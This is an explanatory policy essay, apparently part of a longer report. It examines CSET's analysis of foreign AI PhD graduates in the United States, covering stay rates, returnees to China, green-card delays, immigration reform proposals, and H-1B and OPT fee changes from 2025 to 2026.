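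Returnees may also improve their colleagues' research. In the research behind the Stanford brief, scientists in China who wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time scored about 15 percent higher on a citation-based measure of quality three years later. All of them already had coauthors abroad, so the gain probably didn't come only from making a first international contact. It is unclear whether the same holds in AI, where researchers post most of their papers free online.

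Zwetsloot granted most of this in 2020. He wrote that even a few returnees with the right knowledge can speed up Chinese innovation and that people who stay can take part in transfers. But nobody knew how many scientists were serving from two bases, and there was little recent information on how good the returnees were. Hannas and Chang list channels and give examples but don't estimate how much passes through each, so they don't fill that gap.

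### CSET's answer to the security concern

The 2019 report accepted that some security concerns about foreign AI talent were legitimate but argued against broad restrictions. CSET suggested a task force to coordinate federal agencies, closer work with allies, and more money for open-source intelligence (the systematic collection of public information). It also raised the idea of a disclosure law for foreign talent recruitment, similar to the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who represent foreign governments to register.

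Public information can reveal researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Zwetsloot noted that several US-based researchers whom prosecutors accused of hiding jobs at Chinese universities had listed both affiliations on published papers. An agency could have found them by reading the papers, without banning any visas. Checking publications works less well against someone who advises a Chinese laboratory privately, and a registration law would depend on people obeying it.

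The argument for working with allies was that a student whom America turns away can learn the same things elsewhere. The United States hosted less than 40 percent of Chinese students abroad, and Pan Jianwei, China's leading quantum physicist, had trained in Germany. The argument was less convincing for AI in 2019, when 59 percent of the NeurIPS authors in the earlier sample worked at American institutions and only 10 percent in Europe. By 2025, studying in China had become a more important alternative. Peking University topped the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions, so a student without an American visa could get excellent training at home. Allied governments can do nothing about that, but it also means a ban would deny China less than it once would have.

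The people most worried about technology transfer did not necessarily want fewer Chinese students. Hannas and Chang recommended making it easier for immigrants with AI skills to settle in the United States. Brown's 2018 report said nearly all Chinese graduates would leave. According to the U.S. Department of War, Brown later argued for encouraging them to stay and for more counterintelligence.

Stay rates are most useful for estimating what the United States would lose under a broad ban. A ban that kept out all 100 of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed would have stopped ten people from taking American experience to China. But the United States would also have lost the 87 who stayed, and many of those would presumably have worked in China instead. The ban would have held China back only if the American experience of the ten was worth more to China than the work of everyone else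 the ban sent there. That seems unlikely for a typical group of researchers but more plausible for a few people in military fields, which is an argument for screening individuals. The comparison would also change if many of the 87 were sending their work to China, but no one has measured how many do.

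## What did CSET recommend, and would it keep more graduates?

CSET recommended making it easier for foreign graduates to work after their studies, start companies and get green cards. These changes would probably keep 100 to 250 more foreign AI PhDs a year, out of about 3,000, and would give many of those who already stay more freedom to choose their employer. The House of Representatives passed one of the main proposals in 2022, but it never became law, and since 2025 federal policy has moved in the opposite direction.

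### Why graduates leave

CSET surveyed AI PhDs from top-ranked programs and asked those who had left the United States why. Only 43 of the 254 respondents worked abroad. Of those 43, 60 percent told Aiken and colleagues that job opportunities abroad were "extremely relevant" to the decision, 57 percent said the same of family obligations, and 33 percent said so of the US immigration system. About another quarter called the immigration system somewhat relevant. When respondents gave their reasons in their own words, 23 percent mentioned immigration, for example an expired visa or restrictions on a spouse.

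Immigration therefore mattered to between a quarter and three-fifths of the people who left, depending on the question. *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2021), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited the highest figure. The lower figures better indicate how many people a reform might have kept, since someone who found immigration only "somewhat relevant" might well have left anyway. But about ten of the 43 who left were American citizens, who need no visa. If all 14 people who answered "extremely relevant" were foreigners, they made up about 42 percent of the foreigners who left.

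Sixty percent of noncitizens working in the United States reported significant difficulties with the immigration system. More than three-quarters of them said the difficulties made them more likely to leave, though none had yet left. In a small sample of 24 noncitizens working in other countries, only 3 (12 percent) reported difficulties with the immigration system there.

In its 2019 report, CSET called immigration difficulties and cultural factors the main things that push graduates away. The survey doesn't contradict this, but it suggests that fewer people leave because of visa trouble than for jobs and family abroad, which immigration reform can do little about.

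### Working for small companies

Immigration rules also seem to affect the careers of people who stay. CSET found that among AI PhDs who went into the private sector, more than 40 percent of Americans worked at small companies, compared with less than 20 percent of foreign graduates. Startups often don't have the money to sponsor a visa or the time to wait for a decision.

Some of the gap may come from preference. Aiken and colleagues found that foreign PhDs were less likely than Americans to consider working for a small company, and more likely to name salary as a main reason for choosing their job. But they were also more likely to consider founding a small company, so a general dislike of startups can't explain the gap. Of the foreign PhDs working in the United States, 44 percent had considered immigration when choosing a job, compared with none of the Americans.

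If about 2,700 foreign AI PhDs take jobs in the United States each year and 60 percent of them go to companies, closing the gap would send more than 300 additional people a year to small firms. That is more than any plausible increase in the number who stay.

### What green-card delays do

People's accounts of why they moved can be unreliable. The economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie instead compared where graduates lived with how long they could expect to wait for a green card. Their 2018 study, summarized in a Cato Institute brief, covered foreigners who earned American STEM doctorates between 2001 and 2013. The Survey of Doctorate Recipients recorded where the graduates lived in 2010, 2013 and 2015.

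Kahn and MacGarvie compared graduates by nationality, because EB-2 waits changed over time for Chinese and Indian applicants, while the per-country cap didn't delay applicants from elsewhere. If delays drive people away, the Chinese and Indian stay rates should fall relative to everyone else's when the wait grows. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all foreign graduates equally, such as an American recession. They also controlled for economic and scientific conditions in the home countries, and checked that the result held when they allowed each country its own trend.

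Each year of delay lowered the stay rate of Chinese graduates by 2.4 percentage points relative to graduates from the rest of the world. Indian graduates responded only to very long delays. Their relative stay rate was 8.9 points lower when the wait reached five and a half years or more.

This study is stronger evidence of cause than the survey, but it isn't an experiment. China expanded its recruitment of scientists abroad during the same years. If that recruitment grew when the green-card queue did, it could account for some of the effect the study attributes to the delay. The study also covers all STEM fields, not just AI, and its data stop in 2015.

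Still, the results allow a rough estimate of how many more AI PhDs would stay if the delays ended. In November 2026 the Chinese applicants at the front of the EB-2 queue had waited about three and a half years longer than those from most other countries. The estimate assumes that 37 percent of the 3,000 foreign AI PhDs a year are Chinese and 16 percent Indian, as in the earlier data on computer science and STEM.

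- China: 3.5 years × 2.4 points = 8.4 points, and 8.4 percent of 1,110 graduates is 93
- India: 8.9 percent of 480 graduates is 43
- total: about 136 more people a year

The Indian number may be too low, because people now reaching the front of that queue have waited about thirteen years. The Chinese number may be too high if conditions in China now matter more than they did. Kahn and MacGarvie found that graduates from countries with the lowest scientific output had stay rates 13 percent higher than those from countries with the highest, and Chinese science has improved a good deal since 2015.

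### What each proposal would change

CSET's 2019 report presented its proposals as options for policymakers, each addressing a different obstacle between a student visa and a green card.

| Obstacle | Proposal |
|---|---|
| OPT exists only in regulations, which an administration can change | Write OPT into law |
| Student applications take too long | Clear the processing backlogs |
| A graduate can lose the H-1B lottery | Create a route from study to work in law |
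| A founder has no established employer to act as sponsor | Create a visa for entrepreneurs |
| Green cards can take many years | Lift the numerical caps for graduates in demand |

Writing OPT into law would keep few additional graduates as long as the program runs normally, but it would guard against losing the program. Most foreign graduates who stay rely on OPT at some point, so its loss would do more damage than any other single change. Clearing backlogs would help graduates who have a job offer but can't start on time.

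A student-to-work route would matter more for master's graduates than for PhDs, because many PhDs avoid the H-1B lottery by working for universities, and master's graduates seldom have that option. The founder visa probably wouldn't raise the stay rate much, but it could let more foreign graduates start companies.

Lifting the green-card caps has the best evidence behind it, from Kahn and MacGarvie. It would also help people the exemption doesn't cover, because exempt graduates would no longer take places under the cap and everyone behind them in the queue would move forward.

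Zwetsloot repeated the main proposals in 2021 and added several that don't need a vote in Congress. These included recovering unused green cards and making wider use of national interest waivers, which let workers apply for a green card without an employer's sponsorship. He also suggested raising visa fees to pay for training Americans in STEM.

### If most already stay, what is there to gain?

The United States already keeps more than 80 percent of its foreign AI PhDs, so reform probably can't raise retention much for that group. Fewer than 600 people in each class leave within five years. If immigration was decisive for 23 to 42 percent of them, reform could keep about 140 to 250. The delay study suggests a number near the bottom of that range. The survey figure comes from 43 people and the delay study uses decade-old data, so their agreement is partly luck, but neither suggests a gain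 of more than about eight percentage points.

Oschinski (2025), in a response to a government request for comments on AI policy, argues that green-card backlogs also affect researchers who stay, by leaving them in a legal status that discourages them from starting companies. Stay rates don't reflect this problem, because someone who spends ten years at a large firm waiting for a green card still counts as having stayed.

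The objection also applies only to PhDs. The only estimate for master's graduates, a rough one, suggests that half of the 44,000 foreign graduates a year leave. Raising their stay rate by five percentage points would keep 2,200 more people a year. That is several times the possible gain among PhDs, but nobody has measured how master's graduates respond to visa rules.

CSET replied that past stay rates are a poor guide to the future. Nearly two dozen countries had recently introduced startup visas, and the American share of funding deals for AI startups had fallen from more than 70 percent in 2013 to 40 percent in 2018. Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) quotes the report's warning that even a short-term rise in other countries' appeal could have "long-term and potentially irreversible consequences". The warning is plausible because researchers tend to go where other good researchers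 are. But it was at least premature, since PhD stay rates had not clearly fallen by 2023.

### Do foreign graduates cost Americans jobs?

A more common objection in Washington is that foreign graduates take jobs from Americans or accept lower pay. Partly for this reason, the Department of Homeland Security proposed in October 2026 to charge $70,000 for a graduate's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) lists protecting American workers and combating fraud among the aims. The fraud includes students who stay in the country by claiming to work for companies that don't exist, according to *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026).

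The worry about jobs has some basis. An employer can hire someone on OPT without looking for an American first. Many OPT workers are also exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes, which saves the employer 7.65 percent of their wages. The exemption generally covers only a student's first five calendar years in the country, so it applies to most master's graduates but far fewer PhDs.

However, CSET's slides for the National Academies cite a 2015 study by Giovanni Peri and colleagues, which found that foreign-born STEM workers raised the wages of native workers, particularly those with college degrees. The usual explanation is that new products and companies create work for other people. Visa restrictions also don't help American applicants if companies respond by moving the jobs abroad. The slides cite Britta Glennon's 2020 finding that immigration restrictions led companies, especially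 large ones, to do this.

These are average effects, and some workers have clearly lost out. CSET's slides mention documented abuses, including a 2015 case in which Disney laid off employees who then had to train their foreign replacements. That case has little to do with AI researchers from American universities. But the studies don't report separate effects for AI PhDs either, and Americans with the same degree are the most likely to compete with foreign AI PhDs.

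CSET's evidence on that narrower group is thin. CSET predicted in 2019 that demand for AI workers would far exceed supply, which would leave room for both, but that forecast is seven years old. In the survey, 61 percent of foreign PhDs working in the United States named salary as a top reason for choosing their job, compared with 41 percent of Americans. People who care that much about pay are unlikely to accept a low offer willingly, but they may have little choice if they need the employer to sponsor a green card. If underbidding is a problem, a shorter queue would reduce it by making it easier for these workers to move to a better-paying job.

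A flat fee serves neither of the government's aims well. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, told the department that the fee doesn't distinguish qualified students at responsible institutions from anyone else. The fee would add the same $70,000 to the cost of hiring a leading AI researcher or a junior programmer whom an American could easily replace.

### The House vote of 2022

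In October 2021 Zwetsloot saw a "budding bipartisan consensus" that keeping foreign STEM talent was a matter of national security. In February 2022 the House passed the America COMPETES Act, a large bill on competition with China, by 222 votes to 210. The bill would have enacted two of CSET's main proposals by exempting people with STEM doctorates from the green-card caps and creating a visa for startup founders.

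The Senate's version of the bill had neither provision. Negotiators failed to agree on immigration, and the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August, left both out. Only one Republican voted for the House bill, but this is weak evidence that the consensus was never bipartisan, because members were voting on thousands of pages about trade, climate and other subjects, not just the exemption.

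### Higher fees and new limits since 2025

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. The order generally didn't apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, so its direct effect on graduates of American universities was limited. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states, CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. The government appealed, but it can't collect the fee in the meantime, according to the law firm Littler. Another judge had upheld the fee, and that ruling is also under appeal. Pavithran reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* that Trump extended the order for a year in September 2026.

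The proposed replacement would affect graduates much more. In August 2026 the government proposed a $103,265 fee on every H-1B petition under the annual cap, including petitions for people with advanced U.S. degrees (USCIS, *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*, 2026). Brown University (2026) notes that the fee would apply to recent graduates hired by employers subject to the cap, but not to those hired by universities. The public comment period closed on September 24.

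The OPT fees are also still a proposal. The proposal drew nearly 9,000 comments before the November 9 deadline, many from colleges, which would have to pay the fees. If both sets of fees took effect, keeping one STEM graduate through two periods of OPT and into an H-1B job at a company would cost $203,265, not counting existing charges. H-1B fees are currently about $2,000 to $5,000.

Large AI companies would probably pay the H-1B fee for a researcher they badly wanted, and they might even benefit from it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects the fee to reduce demand so much that some of the 85,000 places could go unfilled, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). If that happened, employers able to pay would no longer face a lottery. The fee would hurt startups and master's graduates most, and the gap in who works at small companies would likely widen.

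Since February 2026, H-1B selection has been weighted toward better-paid workers instead of purely random, as MIT's *USCIS Final Rule on Selection of Cap-Subject H-1B petitions* describes. This should improve the odds for an AI PhD with a high salary at a large company, but not for one whom a startup pays mainly in shares.

In August 2025 the government also proposed admitting foreign students for at most four years at a time, instead of letting them stay until they finish their studies. In June 2026, ABIL (2026), an alliance of immigration lawyers, expected the final rule within weeks. Most doctorates take longer than four years, so a typical foreign PhD student would need at least one extension from USCIS, which would add to the backlogs that CSET wanted to clear.

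The most direct restriction on green cards came on October 8, 2026, when the Department of Labor suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six large IT services firms from the labor certification program, citing alleged fraud. The department would reject both new and pending applications, according to Reuters' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026). It had done the same to the software company Cloudera in May, and said then that it would keep using this power against employers under investigation for possible fraud (Department of Labor, 2026). A company can therefore lose access before anyone has proved fraud.

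For an AI researcher at Microsoft, the suspension could matter more than any fee. If the government rejects a researcher's application, they have no place in the green-card queue, and without one an H-1B normally runs out after six years. The strongest researchers can apply through EB-1 or a national interest waiver, neither of which requires labor certification. The others would have to find a new sponsor or leave.
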